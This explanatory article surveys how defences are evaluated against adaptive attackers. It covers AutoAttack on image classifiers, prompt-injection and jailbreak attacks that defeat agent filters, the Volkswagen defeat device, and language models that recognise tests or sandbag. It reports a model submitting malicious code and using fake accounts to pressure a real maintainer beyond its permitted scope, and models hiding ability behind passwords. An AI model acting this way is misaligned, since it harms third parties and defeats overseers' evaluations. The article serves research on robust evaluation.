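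Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. One network fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 64% to 0%. For the remaining network, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which its developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein did not adjust AutoAttack to each defence, so a developer could no longer get a high score just by being bad at designing attacks.

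But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a specific defence. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. One of the two used a layer that keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump when the input barely changes. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a version of this defence to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the input. AutoAttack also can't be used directly on many defences that reject suspicious pictures instead of labelling them.

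AutoAttack is partly adaptive, because it searches for new changes against each network. But its search method is fixed and known in advance, so a developer can try many defences and publish the one on which the search happens to fail, without intending to cheat. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal rule that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. In that sense, AutoAttack becomes a static test once developers start designing for it. Croce and Hein proposed it only as the minimum test for a new defence. A low score shows that the defence is weak, and a defence that scores high is worth attacking by hand.

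*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard. The leaderboard partly deals with this problem because, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it gives the best known accuracy for each defence alongside the AutoAttack score. A better attack on one defence can therefore change that defence's entry even though AutoAttack stays the same.

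### Scores and costs

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8, which lets an attacker change each value by about 3% of its range, the most robust leaderboard network labelled 75.28% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack. This is a large improvement on 44%, but the network still got about a quarter of the pictures wrong. The CIFAR-10 entries ran only to 2024, so 75.28% may no longer be the record.

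Robust networks are also less accurate when nobody is attacking. The same network labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Some of the difference comes from the design of the networks rather than from adversarial training. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell from 12 percentage points to 7.6. On ImageNet the limit is usually half as large, and the 30 robust networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack. Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely an attack is and how serious a mistake would be, and a leaderboard measures neither.

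### Printed patches

An attacker in the street can't change every pixel a camera records, but can carry a printed pattern. Some patterns, called *adversarial patches*, make an object detector (a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture) miss the person holding them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against these patches, using 13 ways of making patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 pictures. They scored each defence by how well the detector found people, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

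Without a defence, the detectors averaged 31. The three best defences raised the average to 76.5 (NutNet), 76.1 (PAD) and 75.9 (NAPGuard). The patches in this test were designed to fool only the detectors. When the team designed patches to fool the defences as well, PAD remained largely effective, while NAPGuard and NutNet were more vulnerable. SAC, which had averaged 61, was easy to bypass. DIFFender had averaged only 56 but resisted the adaptive patches better than NutNet did, so the original scores were a poor guide to which defences would withstand adaptive patches.

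Zheng and colleagues also retrained some of the defences on their larger collection of patches. SAC's score rose from 4 to 71 on one type of patch that was not in the training data, but these patches were fixed, not designed against the retrained SAC.

PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, and in tests with real printed patches it often mistook people for patches. Zheng and colleagues think that PAD held because its large, complicated model makes the gradient hard for an attacker to follow, and that DIFFender benefits from its randomness. Several of the 2018 defences looked strong because of these same features until somebody found a better way to search for attacks.

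They give a different reason why two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, resist attack. These defences look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, such as unusually high disorder in the image. An attacker can remove the property, but the patch then becomes less effective against the detector. If that is right, a better search would not help the attacker much against these two defences. It might help against PAD, which could be tested by attacking PAD with a random search that needs no gradients.

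## Language-model defences: fixed attack lists against adapting attackers

An attacker can send a language model almost any text, whereas an attacker who alters a picture usually has to keep each change below a limit. Language models therefore face far more possible attacks.

These attacks come in two main forms. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes a prompt to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants the attack in text the model reads. Prompt injection is most dangerous for *agents*, models that can use tools to send emails, pay bills or change files.

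A model can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that stops work whenever it finds planted text has failed its user. Researchers who test defences against prompt injection therefore also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. If they measured only resistance to attacks, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### Five kinds of defence

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around outside material and tells the model not to follow instructions between them, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the material. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks, as with MetaSecAlign, or add a filter, a separate model that checks what the main model reads or writes for attacks. PIGuard is a filter for prompt injection.

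Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON raises an alarm.

All these defences need a model to recognise or resist hostile text. The remaining kind enforces rules outside the model that limit what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read. CaMeL, for example, uses ordinary program code to check where the details of each action came from.

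### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve defences, which included every kind except rules enforced outside the model. They used four kinds of attacker, all following the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works, selects the most promising attempts and updates how it proposes new ones.

- A gradient attacker calculates which changes of wording should help, much as PGD does for pictures. This is less reliable with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts and a small rewording can have unpredictable effects. The team used it on only one defence.
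- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and tries again. Training then adjusts the model to favour whatever worked.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites the promising ones and another scores the results, for up to 800 tries.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

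For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted text. The search attacker succeeded 96% of the time.

RPO is a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attacker in 96%. Attacks succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks; StruQ, which trains a model to resist injections; and Data Sentinel, a hidden check.

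The table gives the results for the other seven defences on AgentDojo, where they protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Search attack | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
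| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Several of these defences barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. Spotlighting, for example, lowered it from 30% to 28%. Combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign lowered it to 1%, but MetaSecAlign alone had already lowered it to 5%.

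The choice of model can also hide the fact that a defence is useless. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases when there was no defence. A developer who tested on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score for any defence, including one that did nothing.

On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing that MELON was there, and 95% of the time when the team gave it the paper and the code. The hidden request therefore made the attack somewhat harder, but it didn't work like a cipher's key, because the attacker could get past the check without learning the secret.

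On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search. Still, a company that relied on the search alone would have judged nine scenarios safe that someone in the contest broke.

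The contest also showed that a defence can look strong or weak depending on what the tester counts. In one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is a large reduction for a company worried about casual attackers, but a company worried about a persistent attacker would care more that some people still succeeded.

### An attacker who sees only whether the attack worked

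Many real attackers can't see a filter's scores or make 800 attempts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences on five models against an attacker with much less access. The attacker knows the general kinds of defence that exist, but not which one the agent uses. It sees only how many times each planted text has succeeded. A language model looks at the earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best new text. That text has to work for several different user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had asked.

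The table shows the results for seven of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
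| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The other three defences were Spotlighting, PromptGuard and a reminder not to obey outside text. Both attacks succeeded against each of them at least 39% of the time.

PIGuard had the sharpest change, from 0% to 28%. The four defences at the bottom of the table, which limit the agent's actions, resisted the attacks much better. CaMeL was the most secure, with neither attack succeeding more than 1.8% of the time on any of the five models. But it also reduced task completion the most on four of them, and on GPT-4o-mini it cut the share of completed tasks from about two thirds to about a quarter. ROPE and Progent caused a much smaller drop on that model. Several of AutoDojo's developers also developed ROPE, so an outside test of ROPE would be useful.

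In some rows AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack, partly because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text instead of reusing an old one. The higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk, as in Narisetty and colleagues' small test of Progent.

AutoDojo's success rate also depended on how precisely the user phrased the request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups. Some specified the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others specified the action but left details to outside material, such as paying a bill described in a file. The vaguest left the action itself open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases with precise requests, 31% with missing details and 54% with the action left open. A filter that detects commands is less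 useful when the user has told the agent to act on whatever it finds.

The 54% comes from only 24 cases built on four user requests, so it is a rough figure. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, two of the three groups of tasks showed the same pattern. In the third, the agent took similar steps however precise the request was, and precision made no clear difference.

### Why the two studies got such different numbers

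The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. AutoDojo's rate was 28% on GPT-4o-mini and no more than about 10% on the other four models. The attackers had different information, since the search received PIGuard's confidence score and the agent's output after each attempt. Their budgets, the models and many of the tasks also differed, and only AutoDojo needed one text to work for several requests.

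Ma and colleagues checked some of these explanations on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised AutoDojo's success rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. Showing AutoDojo the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and its texts became less effective on the agent. So more information doesn't always help a particular attacker, although a better one would have ignored whatever didn't help. Twelve rounds is also far fewer than 800 tries, so the check is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a large budget.

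They also attribute part of the difference to human help in the earlier study. That can't explain the PIGuard figures, which came from the automated search without human guidance.

Another reason the overall gap is smaller in AutoDojo's results is that four of its ten defences limit the agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues tested no defences of that kind. They left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

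He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured the gap again on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the success rate was 21.7% for the most successful fixed attack on each defence and 41.8% for the most successful adaptive one. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable, so some of the 20-point difference may come from that choice.

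### Learning from failed attempts

Extra attempts raise an attacker's chances even without learning, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated this effect from that of learning in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They used three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to fifteen rounds, with memory carried over between them, while the defender started each round afresh.

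After one round, attackers had succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. After fifteen rounds, the rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising. In a separate check on three scenarios, attackers who remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none, so success in those scenarios depended on learning from earlier attempts.

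Memory helped the defender too. In another set of contests, attackers won 57% of the time against defenders that started afresh and 31% of the time against defenders that kept the conversation in memory. A company that lets attackers open a new session after every failure gives them an advantage that many tests don't measure.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps explain why fixed lists are so easy to pass. A list collected by attacking one system may be a weak test of another, even if the second is no harder to attack from scratch.

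The two models also had opposite weaknesses that the overall rates did not show. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Opus gave away a secret in 30 and Gemini in 3. In a scenario where the attacker falsely claimed authority, Gemini failed in 26 and Opus in none. An added paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later contradictions eliminated the false-authority failures in two scenarios but made no difference in the scenario about the secret.

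### Web agents, and a high average that misleads

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that adaptive attacks on defences for these agents succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten attempts per page.

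The 92% is weak evidence about adaptation, because most of the defences barely changed the success rate of the fixed pages, which was about 90% without any defence. The harmful part of each page didn't appear in the screenshot, so a defence that used only screenshots lacked the information it needed.

Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the few defences that had worked on the fixed pages. Against SnapGuard, the rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on agents that receive screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and links, and from 24.3% to 78.3% on agents that see only screenshots. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether the page is malicious. On screenshot-only agents, the rate rose from 60.9% to 88.3% against DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, and from 36.9% to 69.8% against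 a defence that shows the agent examples of safe behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. The success rate of the original pages fell from about 90% to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The test also used fixed pages, so it doesn't measure how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

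### Defences that learn from attacks

Training on a wider range of attacks may work better. RETA, developed by He and colleagues, trains an agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a simulated attacker that is rewarded for variety as well as success, so it can't just repeat one attack. The researchers report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and that the average success rate was below 4% on both models tested.

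This is good evidence that not every trained defence collapses once attackers adapt. It is weaker evidence that RETA is secure, because its own developers ran the test and used six existing attack methods. Like AutoAttack for image classifiers, these methods run a new search against each defence, but the way they search is already known. The simulated attacker was also trained against an undefended model, whereas adversarial training for image classifiers generates new attacks against the defended network throughout training.

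A defence can also keep changing after release. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) first shows the usual problem with a fixed filter. When Llama Guard 3 protected the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time, but an adaptive jailbreak attack succeeded 97.9% of the time, almost as often as with no filter. In the paper's own system, a model reviews each finished task. If an attack has succeeded, the system writes a general rule about what went wrong and applies it to similar requests later. With this system, the same adaptive attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and another attack's success rate fell from 50% to 7.8%.

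In a test on another model, Le and colleagues stopped the updates after 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate over the whole run was 13.4%, compared with 9.4% with continued updates and 23.4% with no defence, so most of the benefit came from the early rules. The system updates only after an attack has worked and the reviewing model has detected it, so it offers little protection against an attacker who saves a new method for one valuable target.

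### Does stacking defences help?

Companies often use several defences together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two defences that face the same prompts. If they let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

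$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 10%. If the failures are independent, $\rho$ is zero and only 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the share is 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second defence adds nothing.

An adapting attacker makes the formula hard to use, because a prompt that beats one defence may not beat another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked seven jailbreak defences separately and then as a stack. They tested 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak.

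One defence, a guard model that classifies requests and responses, provided nearly all the protection. The attack succeeded on 3% of requests against the guard model alone and 2% against the full stack, a difference too small to mean much. Of the six other defences, the best let through 65% on its own. When the six were attacked one at a time, 47% of requests got past every one of them, so a company might have expected a stack of all six to let through 47%. The stack let through 57%, which improved on the best single defence by less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

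Four of the six defences barely reacted to the attackers' prompts, and adding a defence that never reacts can't improve security. The failures of the six were also strongly correlated, but this doesn't prove that they shared a flaw, because the results of two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model were just as strongly correlated. No pair of defences clearly exceeded that level. Much of the correlation seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

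Stacking the defences also increased refusals of harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8% of one set. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly.

The guard model's strong result did not hold against a second type of attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied only jailbreaks and two small, old models, so their percentages may not apply to current systems. But a company can repeat the comparison on its own stack, provided it attacks the whole stack.

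Nasr and colleagues also found that combining filters didn't stop their attacks. They still consider filters useful, because filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attackers.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A filter judges the wording of a text, which the attacker chooses. A rule about where information came from is harder to get around. Suppose an agent may send money only to an account number that the user typed. An attacker can describe another account in many ways, but its number still came from a web page.

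In rough terms, ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive detail and blocks the action if the detail came from untrusted material. CaMeL goes further and divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads the outside material, so planted text may mislead it, but it can't use any tools. Before each action, ordinary code checks the origin of every detail against written policies.

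Progent and DRIFT depend more on a model's judgment. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, which it may revise during the task, and fixed code enforces the list. DRIFT uses a model to plan the task and to judge whether later steps fit the plan. An attacker can therefore try to influence the model's decisions. AutoDojo more than doubled the fixed attack's success rate against DRIFT on all five models, although its own rate never exceeded 9%. Ma and colleagues consider their figures for DRIFT and Progent lower bounds, because they developed the attacks with a cheaper model making the defence's decisions and then tested them with a different one.

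Rules about origin cause problems when the user wants the agent to rely on outside material. To pay a bill from a file, for example, the agent needs the account number in the file. A strict rule would block the payment, so the rule's author has to decide which files to trust. If the author trusts the wrong file, an attacker can supply the account number without any clever wording.

Someone also has to write the rules for each new set of tools. For this reason, Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn. AgentDyn had reported an attack success rate of zero with CaMeL, but the agent had also completed none of its tasks. Progent, which had only slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on AgentDyn from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the completion rate was 43.3%, and AutoDojo's attacks against it succeeded 2.9% of the time. ROPE reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's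 completion rate more, from 36.7% to 25%.

These rules also don't stop jailbreaks, because they are designed for a trusted user, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. They may also fail to stop planted text from distorting what the agent tells the user. For example, a fake review could lead an agent to recommend a bad hotel without the agent taking any forbidden action.

These defences also haven't faced attacks as strong as those that broke the filters. AutoDojo's attacker wasn't told which defence it was attacking and had six rounds. A harder test would give the attacker the policies and use tasks in which the agent has to choose its actions based on what it reads, because those are the tasks where a rule has to let some outside information through.

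## When the thing being tested is the adversary

A test is a method too, and the people who built the object under test may gain if the test gives the wrong result. They can defeat the test without breaking into anything if the object behaves well until the test is over. To do that, the object needs some way to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In a standard emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory, and a driver follows a prescribed schedule of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. The laboratory also controls the temperature and how the car is prepared. Regulators fix these conditions so that they can compare cars and get nearly the same result when they repeat a test. They publish the schedule so that manufacturers know what their cars have to pass.

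The same conditions make the test easy to recognise. On rollers, a car speeds up and slows down for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves, and its speed follows a pattern no ordinary trip would reproduce. A modern engine's computer can receive these signals, so a programmer can make it check for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the legal limit. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

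The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars over set routes in California with portable emissions-measuring equipment. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested in a laboratory, so the team could compare each car's emissions there with its emissions on the road. The team published its results in Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

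These figures didn't prove cheating, because a faulty part or a steep hill can also make a car pollute more on the road. But DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that emissions were high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different system for removing nitrogen oxides, so a single faulty part was an unlikely explanation. The road results led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate, and they found the software.

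Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed Volkswagen's cheating software. The road test worked because it changed the conditions and because Volkswagen hadn't designed the software with road tests in mind. The next manufacturer to consider cheating will know about road tests and could design its software to pass them.

Soon after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices (Fleet Maintenance, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act*). In Europe, a working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process for new cars when ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. The European Union began requiring such tests in 2017.

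A road test is harder to recognise than a laboratory schedule, but parts of it are still predictable. The test equipment is attached to the exhaust and adds weight. The rules also have to define which trips count, such as by limiting temperature and altitude, because a manufacturer can't be held to an unspecified standard. A car could therefore be clean only within those limits. Testers can hide some of the cues by borrowing cars from ordinary owners and varying the route, but the limits remain public. Five years after the scandal, ICCT (2020) still listed undetected defeat devices among the unknowns about emissions from American vehicles.

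### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect the test, but a language model has learned from a huge amount of text and can often recognize a test from the prompt without such code. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It matters most for *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to.

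The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. By this measure, awareness is rising. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. But models don't always mention a test they recognize, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges. The count can also change for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6, but according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals.

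Anthropic therefore also searches a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it works) for signs that the model recognizes a test but hasn't said so, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. For newer models, an investigator with tools for reading these activations reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

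Whether a model recognizes a test depends on the test as well as on the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built tests in which models work as research agents inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use. So realistic tests are possible, at least for the models available in early 2026.

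### An attack that a model took for an exercise

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models with internet access could hack into a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who was not involved in the test, to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

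Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them. It treated real people as part of a test, which is the opposite of Volkswagen's trick. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether other models would do the same. They wrote 100 hacking scenarios in which another model made up the replies from websites and tools, so no attack could reach anybody. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

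| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
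| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had run into practical obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

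The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected they were in an alignment evaluation far more often. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs while it was working. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. Neither figure directly measures what the model recognised as it worked, because the question may have prompted a new suspicion and the 2% leaves out any suspicion the model didn't write down. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of evaluations. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

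A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that it is being judged. This may make it attack more often, because an attack on an imaginary person seems harmless. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning made-up results in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still count those attacks as evidence of a problem, because the task didn't permit them even in a simulation and because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

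### What a good score supports

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $f$ of test runs and recognises the test in a share $r$ of them. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other runs, where the rate is

$$\frac{f}{1-r}.$$

With $r$ at 43%, this is about 1.75 times the measured rate. That correction is modest, but it assumes the recognised runs are otherwise like the rest. In the tests of Mythos Preview, clear cases of recognition came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, where good behaviour matters most.

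A perfect score is harder to correct. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, its rate would be below about 1%, by the same calculation as for the spam filter. (They were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, so the true bound is looser.) But if the model had recognised half of the runs as tests, only the other 150 would be informative about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, and the bound would rise to 2%. If it had recognised 95%, only 15 would be informative, and the bound would be 18%. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory schedule every time, so the laboratory results set no bound on emissions on the road.

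However, a model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. A shop assistant may realise that a customer is an inspector and still serve her the same way as everyone else, in which case the inspector's report is accurate. cheema calls this consistency *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic asks for it in its published guidance for Claude, and says the model may mention that it suspects a test.

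The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is meant to count only cases where awareness shaped a choice. It doesn't measure whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. That estimate would be more useful than the 43% to someone deciding how far to trust the card's other results.

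One way to test whether a model behaves better because it recognizes a test is to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this by suppressing the internal activations associated with being tested. Mythos Preview then behaved slightly worse, and Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive by a larger margin than earlier models had. So recognition was making these models look somewhat better than they were. But suppressing activations may also disturb the model in other ways, so a fair comparison would also measure the effect of suppressing unrelated activations by the same amount.

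Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, starting from a summary of the work so far, and added statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, so it would have done well on a test consisting only of questions. Yet with 16 additions it continued attacking in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

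Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

A model may also gain by looking less capable than it is. Developers decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things, such as hacking. If a model hides its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, developers could release it with too few safeguards.

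Nobody knows for certain which real models deliberately underperform, or sandbag, so a detection method can't be checked against them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made their own test models for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Using the password proved that these two still had the ability. The other three performed at full ability, but the red team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been made. It could compare them with one small model that it knew was not sandbagging.

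The red team trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate this small model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was the indentation of the text describing its tools. It did badly with the usual four spaces and well with two.

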